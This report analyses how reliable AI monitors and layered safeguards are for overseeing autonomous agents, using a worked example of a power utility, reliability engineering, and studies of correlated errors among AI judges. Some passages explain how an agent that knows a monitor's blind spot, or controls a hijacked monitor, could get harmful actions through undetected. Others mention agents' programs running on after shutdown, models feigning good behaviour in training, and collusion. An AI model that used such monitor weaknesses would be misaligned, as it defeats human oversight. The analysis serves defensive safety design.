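Failing closed can also lead people to switch the monitor off, much as constant approval requests drove Codex users to Full Access. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Engineers whose monitor halts work every week would have a similar motive to disable it, and if they did, the system would fail open permanently.

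### Verdicts that arrive too late

Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing their internal agents' work after a session ends. The monitor's score may therefore arrive after someone has approved the agent's code and merged it into the company's codebase.

A late score from the monitor removes the chance to block an action and also makes the other safeguards less effective. When the utility's monitor scores an action before it runs, a flagged action does harm only if review and rollback both fail. If the score arrives afterwards, it is too late for the software to save the earlier settings, so an engineer has to recognize the harm and then rebuild the settings from older backups. Because both steps must succeed, the system handles only 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of harmful actions, even if rebuilding works as often as rollback did. The other 32%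 do lasting harm, compared with 6.9% when the scores arrive in time.

Rebuilding also becomes harder with time, because later actions build on earlier ones. Carlucci and colleagues describe scenarios such as other automated systems picking up harmful output before anyone can stop the agent, and programs the agent started continuing to run after it is shut down. One of the eight hazards they identify is that a company may depend so heavily on its agents that it can't safely shut them down or undo their work. In that case, rollback fails because of the company's own earlier decisions, and a timely alarm would not help.

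### When every safeguard weakens at once

Drift is harder to see than any of these failures because every part keeps working. Carlucci and colleagues looked for it by applying three methods from safety engineering to their composite developer.

STECA, short for Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, starts from a description of how a system is supposed to run and looks for gaps, such as a decision that nobody is assigned to make. AI developers publish no such description, so researchers using the method wrote one from safety frameworks, technical reports and laws. They found about fifty gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents cover monitoring in some detail and name someone who may approve early deployment, but they don't name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops. The researchers stress that companies may well have assigned the missing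 jobs without saying so in public. If a company has not, an alarm serious enough to warrant a pause may not reach anyone who can order one.

STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats a company as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it came late, came when it should not, or never came. The researchers had a language model draft about 250 ways these problems could lead to harm, checked them, and used another copy of the model to group them into about thirty types. Their main example is an order to shut down an agent that arrives after the damage. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the people who received it may have had to follow a slow procedure. No part has failed, so a search for broken parts would miss the problem.

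The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find problems that build up from ordinary variation in everyday work. The researchers used it to model six activities, from writing code with the agent to setting company policy. Policy mattered most for the independence of the safeguards because it determines the agent's permissions, the alarm thresholds and the requirements for human review. Pressure to work faster can therefore loosen all the safeguards together. Permission exceptions pile up, the amount of code grows while the review requirements stay the same, and someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything.

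Each of these changes can look reasonable by itself. If an agent attempts harm once a year and a rule covers one kind of harmful action in twenty, the rule should catch something about once in twenty years, so anyone who judges it by its record will want to delete it. Suppose that over a year or two the utility's monitor goes from missing 5% of harmful actions to missing 8%, the engineers go from wrongly approving 10% to 20%, and the rollback goes from failing 20% of the time to 30%. Nobody would call any one of these changes a breakdown, but together they almost double the share of harmful actions that get through, from 6.9% to 13.5%.

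The safeguards can also become outdated in a day when a company upgrades its agent, because the agent's behavior changes while the monitor's thresholds still fit the old model. The utility's 5% miss rate may no longer hold. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the developer should either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the new model to work the existing safeguards can cover.

Human review can lose its independence even when reviewers don't wait for an alarm. They usually read the agent's explanation together with its code, so they tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it for themselves. The researchers think this would affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. Over months, the agent's code and tests also become part of the standard that people and monitors use to judge its later work.

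The analysis shows how safeguards could weaken, but the researchers say they have not confirmed that this happens anywhere. Public documents describe how work is supposed to be done, which may not be how people do it, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. The researchers did not estimate how likely each problem is, because only developers have the data for that, and even they may not have all of it. Anthropic, for example, has said that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch the behavior of misaligned models. The utility example includes figures for review and rollback, but they are invented.

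### Random failures and targeted ones

FRAM assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best under imperfect conditions. The figures for the utility similarly assume that harmful actions are no more likely than those in the monitor's test to be of a kind the monitor misses.

Suppose there are twenty equally common kinds of harmful action, and the monitor always flags nineteen of them and never flags the twentieth. A test with equal numbers of each kind gives a miss rate of 5%. If the agent does harm only by accident, the utility will probably see something close to 5% in practice. But if the agent, or someone directing it, uses only the twentieth kind, the monitor misses everything. In general,

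miss rate in use = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where each m is the monitor's miss rate for one kind of action, and each w is the share of attempts that are of that kind. A test can estimate the m's, but whoever chooses the actions also chooses the w's, and can put all the weight on the kind that the monitor handles worst. The average miss rate therefore sets no upper limit on how much gets through.

The difference between random misses and a blind spot the agent knows about grows with repeated attempts. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions at random, an agent that needs three such actions to reach its goal has a one in 8,000 chance (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) of completing them without an alarm, so the monitor is still quite good at exposing an agent that keeps trying. But an agent that knows the monitor's blind spot can take all three actions without setting off an alarm.

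A hijacked monitor is worse than one with a blind spot, because it can err exactly when someone is attempting harm, whatever kind of action they take. Tests up to 2026 have found that some monitors can be defeated.

The automated reviewer in Claude Code missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. On a separate set that Apollo Research designed to find its weaknesses, it missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The true rate may well be lower for ordinary mistakes, but it may be much higher against an opponent who can keep searching for new weaknesses, and neither test can establish an upper limit.

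The utility's engineers can still find out how much they depend on the monitor by setting its miss rate to 100% and recalculating. If review and rollback both start only after an alarm, every harmful action gets through. If meter readings trigger rollback instead, only 20% get through, provided that the agent can't alter those readings.

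## How much protection does a second monitor add?

The obvious remedy for a monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions is to add another. Suppose the utility's engineers run two monitors, each with a 5% miss rate, and the software holds any action that either one flags. A harmful action then has to get past both. If the monitors err independently, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. At one harmful action a day, that is one miss every 400 days instead of every 20. (The miss rates in this section leave out mistakes by the engineers and failures of the rollback.)

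This kind of layering is usually called defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, that AI developers are adopting it, with safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. People rarely calculate how much protection the layers add, a gap that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also points out.

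### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a standard correction for backups that fail together. A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts at once from one shared cause, as when a power cut stops both of a building's pumps. The beta-factor model splits each part's failures accordingly. A share β (the beta factor) comes from causes that also disable the backup, and the remaining 1 − β strikes one part at a time. If each monitor misses a share p of harmful actions, the share that both miss is approximately

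((1 − β)p)² + βp

The squared term covers actions that the two monitors happen to miss for separate reasons. The term βp covers actions that they miss for the same reason, where the second monitor is no help. With p at 5%, the utility gets these results:

| β | Harmful actions that both miss | One miss every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 400 days |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 210 days |
| 0.15 | 0.93% | 107 days |
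| 0.5 | 2.6% | 39 days |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 20 days |

Even a small β cancels much of the gain. At β = 0.05 the pair misses almost twice as often as independent monitors would, and at 0.15 nearly four times as often. At the higher value, shared causes account for about four fifths of the remaining misses, so adding more monitors hardly helps. A third would lower the miss rate from 0.93% to 0.76%, and even a hundred could not bring it below 0.75%. To lower it further, the engineers would have to make the monitors more accurate or less alike.

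### Shared failures on oil and gas installations

How much protection a second monitor adds now depends on β. Engineers in the petroleum industry long took its value from expert judgment or from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), working for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, estimated it from the industry's own records in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. Together with staff who knew the equipment, they reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They looked for dangerous faults that stay hidden until somebody tests the part or needs it, which makes them a fair parallel to a monitor's misses. They then counted how many had struck several similar parts at about the same time and for the same reason.

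The suggested beta factors ranged from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. The value rose from 7% to 15% for gas detectors and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers, which close off air ducts.

Many of the causes were mundane. Eleven shutdown valves failed because they were a type that opens on failure, installed where valves that close on failure were needed. Nineteen closed too slowly because of poorly designed hydraulic connections. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together for reasons nobody established, and the same six failed again two years later. The utility's monitors could fail together for similarly mundane reasons even if their models were very different. The software might cut off the end of a long script before sending it to either monitor, or one engineer might set both thresholds too high.

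The SINTEF values are rough. Of 54 level sensors with hidden faults, 13 had failed in three shared events, and three accepted formulas gave a β of 13%, 18% or 24% from the same counts. Estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. Some of the parts that failed together were not backups for each other, which may have raised the estimates. On the other hand, the researchers settled on 20% for fire dampers, although the data pointed to at least 36%.

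The model is also rough, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every backup. Hauge and colleagues point out that real events sometimes disable only two or three parts out of four. A third monitor may therefore add somewhat more protection than the formula implies.

A valve's beta factor does not carry over to an AI model. The useful lesson is that an industry with long experience of redundant safety equipment had assumed less than half as much shared failure as its own records showed. The little direct evidence on AI monitors suggests even more shared failure. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, which implies a β of about 0.46. Assuming a β of 0.15 for two AI monitors is therefore more hopeful than cautious.

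### What the voting rules buy and cost

A second monitor also raises false alarms. How many reach the engineers depends on the voting rule, which sets how many monitors must flag an action before the software holds it. The engineers could hold an action if either of two monitors flags it, hold it only if both do, or run three monitors and require two of them to agree. If the monitors err independently, the miss rates are:

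Either of two: p²

Both of two: 2p − p²

Two of three: 3p² − 2p³

A rule that reduces missed harmful actions also increases false alarms. If each monitor has a false alarm rate of f, the combined rate is 2f − f² under "either of two" and f² under "both of two". The table applies the rules to the utility, where p is 5% and f is 1%, and assumes that β is the same for false alarms as for misses.

| Rule | Misses, β = 0 | Misses, β = 0.15 | False alarms a day, β = 0 | False alarms a day, β = 0.15 |
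|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 0.93% | 199 | 184 |
| Both of two | 9.8% | 9.1% | 1 | 16 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3 | 17 |

The "either of two" rule misses the fewest harmful actions, but it nearly doubles the engineers' work. At β = 0.15 they would get about 185 alarms a day, and one engineer can check only 160 in a shift. If the other 25 actions stay on hold, the backlog grows every day. If the software releases 25 at random without review, the system stops only about 86% of harmful actions. The single monitor flagged 95%, so adding a second one without more staff would make the utility less safe.

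An engineer can solve most of this problem by first reading the alarms that both monitors raise. There are only about 17 of these a day, and they cover 91% of the harmful actions. Spending the rest of the shift on the other alarms would raise the share of harmful actions stopped to about 98%.

The engineers could also use the second monitor only where a miss would be serious. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 daily actions could cut somebody's power, and that all the harmful actions are among them. Using both monitors on those 500, and flagging an action if either finds it suspicious, would reduce misses as much as using both on all 10,000, and would add about four false alarms a day.

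The "both of two" rule suits work in which false alarms do more harm than misses, such as drafting letters. Under this rule, unlike the others, shared failures slightly reduce misses. Either monitor's failure is enough to cause a miss, so failures that coincide affect fewer verdicts than failures that happen separately. The safety equipment specialist exida answered a customer who was puzzled by the same effect in a system with four parts that all had to work.

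"Two of three" misses fewer harmful actions than the single monitor and raises fewer false alarms. At β = 0.15 it cuts misses by about three quarters and the engineers' reading from five hours a day to less than one. At β = 0.5 it still does reasonably well, missing 2.7% of harmful actions and raising about 51 false alarms a day. But the utility has to pay for three monitors and find three models that are trusted and capable.

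Engineers in other fields choose between these rules by asking whether it is safe to stop. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes CANDU nuclear reactors, in which two different computer systems each control a separate shutdown mechanism. Either system can shut the reactor down alone, and an unnecessary shutdown costs money but endangers nobody. An aircraft can't stop in mid-flight, so Airbus has one flight computer check another, and if they disagree, the pair switches off and a different pair takes over. Like the reactor, an agent that reads meters can usually be stopped safely, but one that is restoring power to a hospital may need a backup to take over.

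### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A copy of a program contains all of the original's mistakes, whereas a spare valve may outlast the original. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming to get around this problem. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

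*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on a million random ones. The researchers counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for a case differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

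Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would give about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

No student had copied another, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

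Voting still removed roughly 94% of the failures. A later paper gives an average failure rate of about 700 in a million for one program and 40 in a million for three programs voting. If the programs had failed independently at the published rates, three programs voting would have failed only about once in a million. The reduction is excellent for most purposes, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have expected a failure rate dozens of times too low.

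### The dispute over the experiment

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and from his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of the method. They said that the programmers were students working alone, that 200 trial cases were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began.

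In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said the 200 cases were only a final screening after the students' own tests, and that the specification was short because it described what the program should do but not how. UCLA's 64-page specification, they argued, prescribed many of the algorithms and so made the programs more alike. They also noted that the critics' own experiments had used students.

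Their strongest point is that the UCLA group counted identical faults in the code but didn't test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson were right in their narrow claim that independence did not hold for their problem and that nobody should assume it where lives are at stake. Bishop agrees that it cannot be assumed, but his review also supports the critics' belief that a better process helps. Later teams with clearer specifications and more testing produced fewer shared faults. An average trio of the NASA programs had a failure rate only four times lower than a single program's, while in a later flight-control experiment the improvement was about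 thirteenfold. The interceptor problem may also have been close to a worst case, because its logic masks many errors on most inputs and lets them all cause failures on the same few.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents from several companies to write programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the screening. On 429 of a million tests, more than one program failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

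Voting helped here as well. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs would outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share. The pattern was similar with larger panels. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve AI models and 224 programming problems, and according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote of five programs achieved less than half of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

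### Why separate monitors miss the same actions

Two monitors can fail together even if they have nothing in common, simply because some harmful actions are hard for anyone to recognize. Suppose that each of the utility's monitors misses 2% of the harmful actions when they are easy to spot and 32% when they are hard, and that one in ten is hard. The average miss rate is still 5%:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05

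Suppose also that on any given action the monitors err independently. The share that both miss is then

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32² ≈ 0.0106, or about 1.1%

That is more than four times the 0.25% that the engineers would get by squaring the average, and nearly all of it comes from the hard actions. In general, for two monitors that find the same actions hard,

joint miss rate = p² + V

where V is the variance of the miss rate from one action to the next. V is zero only if every harmful action is equally hard to spot, which is never likely. In this example the effect matches a β of about 0.18, with no shared software, training or staff. An agent that deliberately chose hard actions would get about 10% of them past both monitors.

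By the same reasoning, a pair could do better than two independent monitors if they find different actions hard. Suppose each misses 32% of its own difficult tenth and 2% of everything else. Only 0.16% of actions would then get past both. Bishop reports a real case from an experiment with nuclear protection software, in which two programs never failed on the same input. One had a fault that could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other had a fault in a similar function that could only turn a 1 into a 0.

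A second monitor's average score is therefore a poor guide to its value. The utility's engineers would learn more by collecting the harmful actions that the first monitor missed and testing how many of them the second one catches. If the first monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the second catches 80% of those, the pair misses 1%. This estimate needs a large test, because a hundred harmful actions would yield only about five misses, and a thousand about fifty.

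### Do the layers of AI safety fail independently?

The question applies to every safeguard against harmful AI, from training methods to monitors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between, with β as the share of each technique's failures that come from a cause common to all ten. With a β of only 0.15, the ten techniques would still fail together 1.5% of the time.

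Dung and Mai examined where real techniques fall between these extremes by comparing seven methods of making AI models safe with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. These include models learning early in training to feign good behavior, AI systems colluding, abilities growing very quickly, and judging a piece of work being about as hard as producing it.

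The three methods that take the fewest resources to use with current models share five of the seven failure modes. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. In the second, an AI model gives the ratings. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Because their failure modes overlap, a developer who used all three together would have less protection than three independent methods would give.

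Other combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that feigns good behavior. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty, and it is vulnerable to early deception. The two methods share only one failure mode, the risk that a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two methods can be combined.

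The comparison rests on the researchers' judgment, and they call it highly exploratory. It contains no failure rates, so it can't be used to calculate β. Two methods may also share a failure mode without failing at the same moment. Some entries are debatable. For example, the researchers' table marks iterated amplification as free of both deception and collusion, but their text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. The researchers compare only training and design methods, not monitoring, though they consider monitoring promising as an extra layer because it works so differently from those methods.

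They advise favoring techniques that fail in different circumstances, even over techniques that fail less often. The utility's figures support this. Suppose its engineers add a second AI monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions but has a β of 0.5 with the first. Together, the two would miss 2.6%. Pairing the first monitor with a fully independent one would work just as well even if the independent one missed 51% of harmful actions, provided it did not raise more false alarms than the engineers could handle.

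## Do different AI models make different mistakes as monitors?

An operator who wants monitors that fail separately will probably choose models from different companies. Researchers have found that such models make many of the same mistakes, even though each company has its own engineers, data and training methods. The evidence comes mainly from AI judges, models that grade answers or label texts, because researchers can collect thousands of their judgments and compare them with known answers.

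### The effective number of votes

A panel of judges who tend to be wrong together carries less information than its size suggests. The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Each judge has a list with a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and a pair's correlation is the correlation between their two lists. It is 0 if knowing one judge's mistakes doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

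The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for groups of people who tend to give similar answers. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of k errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, and the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so a panel with a φ of 0.25 is equivalent to at most four independent votes, however many judges it has.

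For two monitors, φ does much the same job as the beta factor. If each monitor misses a share p of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p)

At the power utility, where p is 5%, a φ of 0.15 gives 0.96%, compared with 0.93% for a beta factor of 0.15.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families, each family being the models of one developer. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the main dataset φ averaged 0.391, so the panel was worth

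9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes

In that dataset, MNLI, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judge decides which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and simulated how the nine judges would have done if they had kept their individual error rates but voted independently.

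| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 percentage points lower than a panel of independent judges would have. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about one unanimous label in 5,000 would have been wrong.

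The difficulty of the items explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI in Kohli's simulation, which measured difficulty by sorting the items into three groups according to how much people had disagreed about them. Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Difficulty may explain more than that, though, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard. Kohli also applied the formula to people, drawing ten human labels at random for each item, and found that the ten were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The draws for any given item were independent, so the whole shortfall came from some items being harder than others. Nine judges with no shared quirks would therefore also have scored fewer than nine votes. Four to six votes is a fairer standard for the panel, which scored about half that.

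Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the judges' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Why smarter vote counting did not help

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority vote. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than the majority vote. The second, weighting each judge by its known accuracy, scored 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and a vote among judges with independent errors on any dataset. The third method chose weights to cancel out correlated errors. It closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

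At least one judge was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items, so a method that always picked a correct judge when there was one would have reached that accuracy. But it is rarely possible to tell from the votes alone when a minority is right, and weights chosen in advance can't change from item to item.

A larger panel doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three language datasets and found the panel worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes for finding the one correct label. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people for reproducing the full spread of human opinion. The lower figures are more relevant to a monitor, because deciding whether an action is harmful is closer to finding the correct label.

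### Which models share mistakes

The most extensive comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and ratings of how well resumes fitted job descriptions. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among the 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

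These percentages can't go into the formula for effective votes, because they measure how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, while φ measures whether models tend to be wrong on the same items. A monitor judging a harmful action can give only one wrong answer, which is to let the action through. Still, the results are good evidence that models share misconceptions and don't just guess when they don't know.

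Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was based on a close relative of the other. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An operator who had paired these two to get independent judgments would have been running practically the same model twice.

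More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. This makes it harder for operators to find monitors that are both accurate and different. Kohli's panel had a similar pattern. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60.

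Careful selection can make a panel of judges more diverse. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the top six in individual accuracy, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. A mediocre judge can evidently help a panel more than an excellent one that makes the same mistakes as the other members. However, finding such a judge requires items with known answers, and a utility may have few known examples of harmful commands.

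### Three monitors with the same correlation

The average correlation between pairs of monitors does not show how often all of them miss the same action, which matters a great deal to the utility. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, and any two of them both miss 2%. Each pair then has a φ of about 0.37, close to Kohli's average, and the three are worth 1.7 votes. The share of harmful actions that gets past all three could still be anywhere from zero, if each monitor always catches what the other two both miss, to 2%, if every action that gets past two monitors also gets past the third. If the software holds an action whenever any monitor flags it, the utility would have no misses in the first case and one every 50 days in the second.

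Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also measured that rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction, but even the low end of that range is above it. An operator who estimated the protection of a large panel from its average correlation would therefore probably be too optimistic.

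### When panels beat a single large judge

Some tests have favored panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched reference answers. The table shows each judge's agreement with human graders on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average in the fifth row is calculated from the three rows above it.

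| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Average of the three small models | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. It was also less prone to favoritism. In a separate test of chatbot rankings, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth.

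Part of the panel's success came from GPT-4 being a poor judge for this task. On Natural Questions, each of the small models alone beat it. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was reading too much into a simple matching task, and when they told it not to overthink, its score rose from 0.627 to 0.725. They worked at Cohere, which makes Command R, so they had some interest in showing that small models can do the work.

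The panel beat the average of its members on every set, but it beat its best member on only two of the three, and by small margins. Kohli's results are similar. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, the best judge scored 71.8%, and the panel scored 72.0%. A majority vote cancels mistakes that only a few members make, which raises the panel's score above the average. But it also lets several mediocre judges outvote an excellent one, which can pull the panel's score below the best judge's. Researchers with nearly identical data can therefore disagree about whether panels work, depending on whether they compare the panel with its average member or its best one.

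If the utility has reliably identified the best monitor for its own commands, it should compare a panel with that monitor. If it would otherwise choose a monitor by reputation, comparing the panel with the average monitor is fairer, and a panel is a good way to guard against a bad choice. The best judge can also change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate of Kohli's nine judges on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI, which differs from MNLI only in its sentences. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, although a varied panel did beat repeated answers from one model of equal quality.

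### Mistakes the whole panel shares

Disagreement within a panel is a useful warning, but it doesn't appear when every judge makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such a mistake from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge rates an answer two points too high. Accurate judges would give the same scores to an answer that really was two points better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the mistake requires outside information, such as a test with a known result.

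Afrin and Shihab were mainly interested in what happens when something searches for high scores. An agent might draft many versions of a plan, for example, and the software might run whichever version the monitors rate safest. The winning version may really be the safest, or it may be the one whose danger the monitors most underestimate. If the panel is worth n votes and each judge's error has standard deviation σ, then the expected amount by which the panel overrates the winner among K candidates is at most

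σ√(2 ln K / n)

provided that very large errors are rare and any error common to all the candidates is left out. The bound rises slowly with K, but it never levels off. One judge choosing among 32 candidates has the same bound as Kohli's panel choosing among 32 to the power of 2.18, or about 1,900. Nine independent judges could choose among 35 trillion before reaching it. A panel of similar models therefore postpones the problem, but an automated search could get through 1,900 candidates quickly.

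In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had up to five judges choose among as many as 32 attempted solutions. The full panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge and overrated its choices less. No weighting scheme picked correct solutions clearly more often than a plain average of the scores. The gains may be unusually small because the model that wrote the attempts got only about 3% of them right, which left the judges few correct solutions to find.

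*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. It tested 15 openly available models from five families on five datasets, using probes on the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

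This follows from the formula for two monitors. The probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so two fully independent probes would still both be wrong on about 4% of claims, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that part. The utility's monitors are more accurate, so correlation accounts for most of their shared misses. With p at 5%, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both miss from about 2.0% to 1.5%. Choosing a different model family is therefore more worthwhile for accurate monitors than Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest, but halving the second monitor's miss rate with φ still at 0.36 would reduce the share slightly more, to about 1.35%.

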